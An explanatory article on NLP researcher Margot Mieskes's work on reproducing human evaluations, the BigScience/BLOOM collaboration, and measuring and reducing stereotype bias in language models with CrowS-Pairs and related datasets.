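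The team wanted to find out what makes some human evaluations easier to reproduce than others. To find experiments to repeat, it searched the ACL's main conference and journal for 2018 to 2022 and found 177 papers. It removed those that had no suitable experiment, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have cost more than about $2,000 in payments to judges, which left 116. Fewer than 5% of these had enough public information for the experiment to be repeated. In 59 of the 116, it was unclear even how many people had taken part.

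The team therefore wrote to every paper's authors and received replies for 39% of the 116 papers. Many who replied could not help, most often because they had since left their university post and nobody had kept the files. The team ended up with complete details for experiments in 15 papers, or 13% of the total. This is the share of papers that the team could consider reproducing, not a success rate.

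The team selected six experiments and found flaws in five. The problems included showing judges items in a fixed order instead of the intended random order, and publishing figures that made systems look better or worse than they were. In one case, researchers had used a preferred judge's verdict instead of an average. Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such errors are, though the team had not set out to find flawed experiments.

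### The listening test

Two laboratories repeated each of the six. H_da and the Zurich University of Applied Sciences both received Florian Lux and Thang Vu's test of computer-generated German speech. Lux and Vu had trained a model on eight other languages and then adapted it to German with only 30 minutes of recordings. They compared this model with one trained on 29 hours of German, in each of two speech systems, Tacotron2 and FastSpeech2. Listeners heard both versions and chose the one that sounded more natural, or neither.

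Mieskes and Benz (2023) describe their repeat in *h da@ReproHum*. They had 37 participants, close to the original 34. The Zurich figures come from *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023), which compares all three tests and gives an overview of a joint exercise in which laboratories repeat published evaluations.

| Listeners' choice | Lux and Vu | h_da | Zurich |
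|---|---|---|---|
| Tacotron2: 30-minute version | 52% | 26% | 29% |
| Tacotron2: 29-hour version | 11% | 23% | 29% |
| Tacotron2: no preference | 37% | 52% | 41% |
| FastSpeech2: 30-minute version | 25% | 41% | 50% |
| FastSpeech2: 29-hour version | 31% | 13% | 12% |
| FastSpeech2: no preference | 43% | 46% | 38% |

Mieskes and Benz measured the gap with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For two numbers, this is half their difference divided by their average. It is 13 ÷ 39, or about 34%, for the first row, and below 10% for only one of the six rows.

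One possible explanation is that someone swapped the labels of the two systems at some point, since the FastSpeech2 figures in the Zurich column are almost exactly the original's Tacotron2 figures. Mieskes and Benz thought this increasingly likely after seeing the Zurich results, but nobody has shown that it happened. Belz and Thomson add that the h_da figures would not confirm the original even if the labels were switched back.

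Other differences could also have affected the results. The original listeners studied computational linguistics and were used to synthetic speech, whereas those at h_da had no such training. Lux and Vu also generated new recordings for the repeat, which may not have sounded exactly like the first set.

Mieskes and Benz next tried to rebuild the system, beginning with the German speech corpus that Lux and Vu had used. One link was dead until the corpus's authors repaired it, and a hard-coded address for a text archive no longer worked. Then the software could not process several files from one of the five main speakers. Leaving that speaker out would have changed the corpus, so they gave up.

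They got further with the speech model, on which another student, Jonathan Baum, ran experiments. They had to guess which of two versions of the corpus Lux and Vu had used and how many rounds of training they had run, because neither detail was in the original paper. The adapted Tacotron2 model trained in under two and a half hours, in line with the original claim of about two, but its sound quality, pronunciation and intonation were noticeably different.

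The values and findings differed, but the broad conclusion was the same. In all three tests, there was little sign that listeners found speech produced from 29 hours of German recordings more natural than speech produced from 30 minutes. Mieskes and Benz accept that the method that uses less data is viable.

### Standardize first, then repeat twice

By then the ReproHum team had changed its plan. If the original experiment contained mistakes and a repeat gives different results, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from those mistakes or from unreliable human judgements. Correcting the mistakes first doesn't solve this, because the laboratory is then running a different experiment from the one it wants to check.

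Under the new plan, the team takes an existing experiment, corrects its flaws and settles every open detail. Two laboratories then run the standardized version independently, and the team compares their results with each other. This is a fair test of whether an evaluation of that kind is repeatable, but it is weaker evidence of whether the original published result was right.

Belz and Thomson (2024) report the next round in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. The organisers had stopped trying to match every detail of the original experiments, because they thought a sound experiment's results should hold despite small differences. Where a detail was unclear, the two laboratories agreed on one solution and both used it. The report still compares the repeats with the originals as well as with each other.

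The results varied widely. In a test of programs that paraphrase text, both repeats ranked the four systems in the same order as the original. In a test of meeting summaries, a subject Mieskes had worked on earlier, judges originally rated the reference summaries 4.70 out of 5 for informativeness. One repeat produced a rating of 4.60 and confirmed 18 of the 21 comparisons between pairs of systems. The other produced a rating of 2.40 and confirmed only 12, not much better than chance.

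H_da was not among the laboratories in the 2024 round, and the ACL Anthology's list of Mieskes's publications, which runs to 2026, has no ReproHum or ReproNLP paper after 2023. She has kept speaking on the subject, and in the 2025 talk she said the field has a "replication crisis".

Commercial language models have since added a difficulty that did not arise in any of her studies, because their owners can change them at any time. *What Limits Us?* (2026), which analyzes the limitations that authors admit in their own NLP papers, includes such a warning about experiments with GPT-4. The researchers applied the label "Reproducibility Gap" 181 times, 1.13% of the total. The true share is probably much higher, because authors who had lost their files or misreported a setting would often not know to mention it.

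## What has she done and said about bias and ethics in language models?

In 2021 and 2022, Mieskes helped organise BigScience, an open research collaboration that built a large multilingual language model. Companies owned most models of that size and often kept them private, so few outside researchers could study them. BigScience's founders wanted to build one in the open and consider its social effects from the start.

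The project grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and the two French public bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer. Participants formed 10 working groups, a number that later rose to 30. Some groups designed and trained the model, while others worked on its data, its evaluation, legal questions or the project's carbon footprint.

In July 2022 the collaboration released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. It learned from text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) credit Mieskes under both organisation and broader impacts. The broader impacts heading covers the ethical charter, licence, privacy, social impacts and carbon footprint, so the credit doesn't show which of these she worked on. Newer models have long since overtaken BLOOM, but the collaboration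 led to projects such as BigCode, on models for programming, and BigLAM, on material from libraries, archives and museums.

### The Social Impact group and the ethical charter

Mieskes co-chaired the Social Impact Meta Group with Karën Fort and Michael McKenna, according to BigScience's list of working groups. Each working group was responsible for the social effects of its own decisions. The meta-group's job was to connect them by sharing skills, proposing general guidelines and finding questions that several groups had in common. The list describes it mainly as a place for discussion and records no results, so its influence is hard to judge.

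A separate group of scholars of law and ethics did the project's most visible ethical work. This work led to the charter, to a licence that sets conditions on how people use BLOOM, and to a week-long event at which 30 legal scholars examined the law in different countries.

Mieskes co-wrote *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), a case study that describes how participants drafted the charter. The charter lets people rank its values differently without treating any as unimportant. It also separates values that matter for their own sake, such as inclusivity, from those that help to achieve them, such as interdisciplinarity. Getting people to take part was hard until there was a first draft to discuss. The organisers used a questionnaire to ask participants about the latest version, which reached those with no time for ethical debate but left less room for nuance.

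### What the organisers learned

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience. Akiki and colleagues could identify 365 of them, roughly 30%, who contributed directly to the released work. These contributors lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States.

When the project ended, the organisers surveyed the participants and received 24 answers. About 17 respondents (almost 70%) said they would join a follow-up project, and nobody ruled it out. But the 24 were only 2% of those who had registered, and people who had dropped out or been disappointed may well have ignored the survey, so it can't show how satisfied participants were in general.

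The survey is more useful as a list of problems. Respondents rated communication within their groups highly but communication between groups much lower. Some disliked the dominance of English, and people who joined late struggled to find their way around the many groups and channels. Most suggestions for a future project were for more steering, more funding or a chance to join earlier.

The case study adds further criticisms. BigScience never became a legal entity, partly because setting one up would have taken too long. Without one, individuals could join more easily, but the project could not pay them or cover expenses other than computing. The supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, so groups had to work in parallel on tasks that should have been done in sequence. For example, rules for managing data should have come before the search for data.

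Participants made decisions by consensus, which was difficult near deadlines, and Hugging Face often solved the problem by committing its own resources. Two of its employees managed the programme, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues write that without this help it is "far from certain" that the project would have accomplished as much. This admission is significant because the project was meant to widen research beyond a few companies, and more so because three of the seven authors worked for Hugging Face.

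### How CrowS-Pairs measures bias

Much of Mieskes's research on bias uses CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs for testing whether a language model assigns higher probability to stereotypes. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid online workers in the United States to write the pairs. Each pair contrasts a disadvantaged group with an advantaged one, and only the words that identify the group should differ, as in "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". Other workers then checked the 2,000 pairs, and 1,508 remained. These cover nine types of bias: race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability, physical appearance and socioeconomic status.

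The test was designed for masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. It hides the shared words one at a time and records how probable the model finds each of them, given the rest of the sentence. It never hides the words that identify the group. A model may find "John" more probable than "Shaniqua" simply because "John" is more common in its training text, and the test is meant to exclude that effect. The score of a sentence is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

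score = log P(first shared word | rest of sentence) + log P(second shared word | rest of sentence) + …

Adding logarithms ranks the sentences in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a model gives "can't" a probability of 0.05 in both sentences, but gives "drive" a probability of 0.04 in the sentence about women and 0.03 in the sentence about men. The products are 0.0020 and 0.0015, so the stereotypical sentence scores higher.

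The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyping sentence wins. A score of 50 means no overall preference. Nangia and colleagues measured 60.5 for BERT, 64.1 for RoBERTa and 67.0 for ALBERT, all widely used English models at the time.

The stereotype score measures how often a model prefers the stereotype, but not how strongly. A model that slightly prefers the stereotype in 825 pairs gets the same score of 55 as one that strongly prefers it in as many pairs. A model can also score 50 despite strong stereotypes about some groups if it leans the other way on others.

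In a 2023 interview for her university's magazine, Mieskes gave a simpler explanation, in which the model fills the gap in "… can't drive" with "men" or "women". This conveys the idea, but it compares the probabilities of the group words, a comparison Nangia and colleagues designed their test to avoid.

### Criticism and a revised version

In 2021 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues questioned whether CrowS-Pairs is a valid measure of bias. One example in the original CrowS-Pairs paper is clearly flawed because it contrasts "mentally ill people" with "white people", who are not their counterparts. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, adds that CrowS-Pairs focuses on the United States and that short, isolated sentences cannot capture biases that depend on a longer context.

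Aurélie Névéol and colleagues produced a French version in 2022. The revised corpus corrects some of the problems Blodgett's group had identified and adds 200 pairs based on stereotypes collected from French speakers. Le Scao and colleagues report that masked models' results on the revised corpus did not differ significantly from those on the original, so the corrected flaws probably don't explain why models had scored above 50. This doesn't answer the wider objection that a model's preference between two short sentences may reveal little about how it behaves in use.

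When BigScience tested it on the revised pairs, BLOOM scored 49.8 in English and 50.6 in French. BLOOM predicts the next word instead of filling gaps, so the researchers adapted the method by prompting it to choose the more likely or realistic statement. They took the scores as a sign of little overall bias, but a model choosing at random would also score 50, and BLOOM was close to random on several other prompted tests before further training. The scores are therefore weak evidence that BLOOM had learned few stereotypes, and Le Scao and colleagues recommend checking them against other measures.

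### Stereotypes in more languages

In autumn 2022, Mieskes and a master's student took on the German part of an international project to extend CrowS-Pairs to more languages. The project led to *Your Stereotypical Mileage May Vary* (2024), a paper by Fort, Mieskes, Névéol and 20 others. Starting from the French version, they produced 11,139 new sentence pairs in seven additional languages, covering the same nine types of bias.

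The work involved more than translating the words, because stereotypes differ from country to country. Mieskes's examples in *Spotlight on bias*, the university magazine article based on the interview (Welsch, 2023), include the French cliché that Parisians are moody, which is not widespread in Germany. Many American stereotypes about Black people also do not apply in the same way in Germany. But the claim that women can't drive turned up in one language after another.

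Mieskes also gave early results in the interview, about 55 for German models and about 60 for American ones, and concluded that the German models were "better". The 2024 paper, however, tested models trained on one language and models trained on many, and found that they favoured stereotypes in most bias categories in every language, including German.

The paper also warns that results are difficult to compare across languages and cultures, so the gap between 55 and 60 does not show that German models are less biased. The models were trained on different data, and the test sentences are not equivalent. A German model might not reproduce an American stereotype because it rarely appears in German text, but still reproduce a local one that the test leaves out.

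Grammar can also change the test. In English, "a female astrophysicist" and "a male astrophysicist" differ by one word, but in German both the article and the noun change, from *eine Astrophysikerin* to *ein Astrophysiker*, which leaves fewer shared words to score. *You reap what you sow*, a BigScience paper that Mieskes did not co-write, calls for better documentation, attention to biases other than gender, and tests that account for cultural differences.

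### Removing bias from a model

Mieskes was third author of *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a bias correction made with text in one language also works in others. The researchers used multilingual BERT with English, French, German and Dutch. Of the five methods they compared, SentenceDebias worked best.

A language model represents a sentence as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. SentenceDebias looks for directions in that space that correspond to a bias. For gender, it collects sentences that contain words such as "he" and "she", and makes copies with those words swapped. It then calculates the directions in which the representations vary most and treats them as the bias. Finally, it subtracts the part of each representation that lies along those directions:

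corrected representation = original representation − its component along the bias directions

With only two dimensions, if the first were the bias direction, correcting a sentence at (3, 4) would move it to (0, 4). The method assumes that the directions it finds contain the bias and little else, which may not be true.

SentenceDebias reduced bias, measured as the distance from a stereotype score of 50, by 13% on average across the language combinations. With that reduction, a model that scored 60, for example, would fall to 58.7. The table shows the average distance from 50 when the correction used English text, so lower is better.

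| Language of the test | Before | After SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6.11 | 7.78 |
| French | 11.11 | 10.00 |
| German | 9.33 | 6.57 |
| Dutch | 17.66 | 15.14 |

The correction helped in the three other languages but made English slightly worse. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to overcompensation, in which a model already fairly close to 50 starts to prefer the less stereotyping sentences. Before the correction, multilingual BERT was further from 50 in German than in English, the reverse of Mieskes's early figures. The two comparisons use different models and samples, which is another reason not to rank languages by their scores.

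The evidence for the 13% is thin. The team used three random samples of 40 pairs, so a changed result on one pair moves a sample's stereotype score by 2.5 points. They chose this size because results on the samples had an average correlation above 75% with those on the full English set. Most of the sentences were translations of American stereotypes, and the choice of names significantly affected the model's predictions. The researchers acknowledge these last two problems, and that they tested only one model and four related languages from similar cultures.

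*Bias Beyond English* (2025) has since examined the same question in XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual model, using training text selected in a similar way.

### When people disagree about sexism

CrowS-Pairs fixes in advance which sentence is the stereotype, but real comments are often less clear, and people disagree about them. Woodrow and Mieskes, both at h_da, treated such disagreement as information instead of error in *Detecting Sexism and Its Severity in German Online Comments* (2025). Mieskes had worked on a related problem in 2019, when she and three co-authors entered a competition on detecting offensive German tweets.

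The comments came from *GERMS-AT*, Krenn, Petrak and colleagues' corpus of about 8,000 posts from an Austrian newspaper's online forum. Professional forum moderators rated the posts from 0 (not sexist) to 4 (highly sexist). Woodrow and Mieskes trained their models on 4,486 comments, which had an average of five ratings each.

One commenter asked, "Was soll das depperte Sternderl?" ("What's with the dumb little star?"), mocking the asterisk that some German writers use to include all genders. Four annotators rated the comment 0, three rated it 1 and three 2. Whether it counts as sexist depends on how the ratings are combined, as the table shows. The last two columns give each model's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, which combines how often the model's labels are right with how many of the relevant cases it finds.

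| Rule for the label | Label for the asterisk comment | BERT | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist if at least one annotator thinks so | Sexist | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Sexist if most annotators think so | Sexist | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Sexist only if all annotators think so | Not sexist | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Do annotators disagree on whether it is sexist? | Yes | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Most common rating from 0 to 4 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

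The comment is sexist by majority vote, but its most common single rating is "not sexist". A forum that used the first rule would flag more comments and risk more false alarms. Under the third rule, it would miss any comment that even one annotator considered harmless. Choosing between the rules is a moderation decision that the forum would still have to make with a more accurate model.

Woodrow and Mieskes also trained the models to predict how the ratings would be distributed. If two of five annotators see no sexism and three do, the correct answer is 40% "not sexist" and 60% "sexist". Multilingual BERT's predictions were slightly closer to the correct distribution than BERT's, and it also did better under three of the five rules. Beating BERT is a modest achievement, though, because the version they used was trained on English text. They did not test a model trained specifically on German,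 so the study doesn't show how well the best available system would have done.

### Her public views

Mieskes gave the magazine interview in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. She had asked ChatGPT for a sonnet in the style of Shakespeare and thought it was "pretty good". She found this impressive because people associate literature with creativity, but said its writing seemed less eloquent the more closely she examined it. She was commenting on an early version, so her remarks are not a guide to what current models can write.

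Her main concern was how many people language technology reaches. Welsch reports her saying that it was a niche in the 1990s but that everyone now comes into contact with it, and that it affects many people "without them being aware of it". She therefore thought researchers should deal with ethical and social questions as the use of these tools grows.

Mieskes said that everyone has biases and that they are part of how people communicate, but that if machines reinforce them, people should try to limit the effect. The stereotype score cannot show whether a model reinforces bias, because it compares the model with an even split rather than with the people who use it or the text it learned from. A score of 60 could mean that the model has strengthened a bias, copied it or weakened it.
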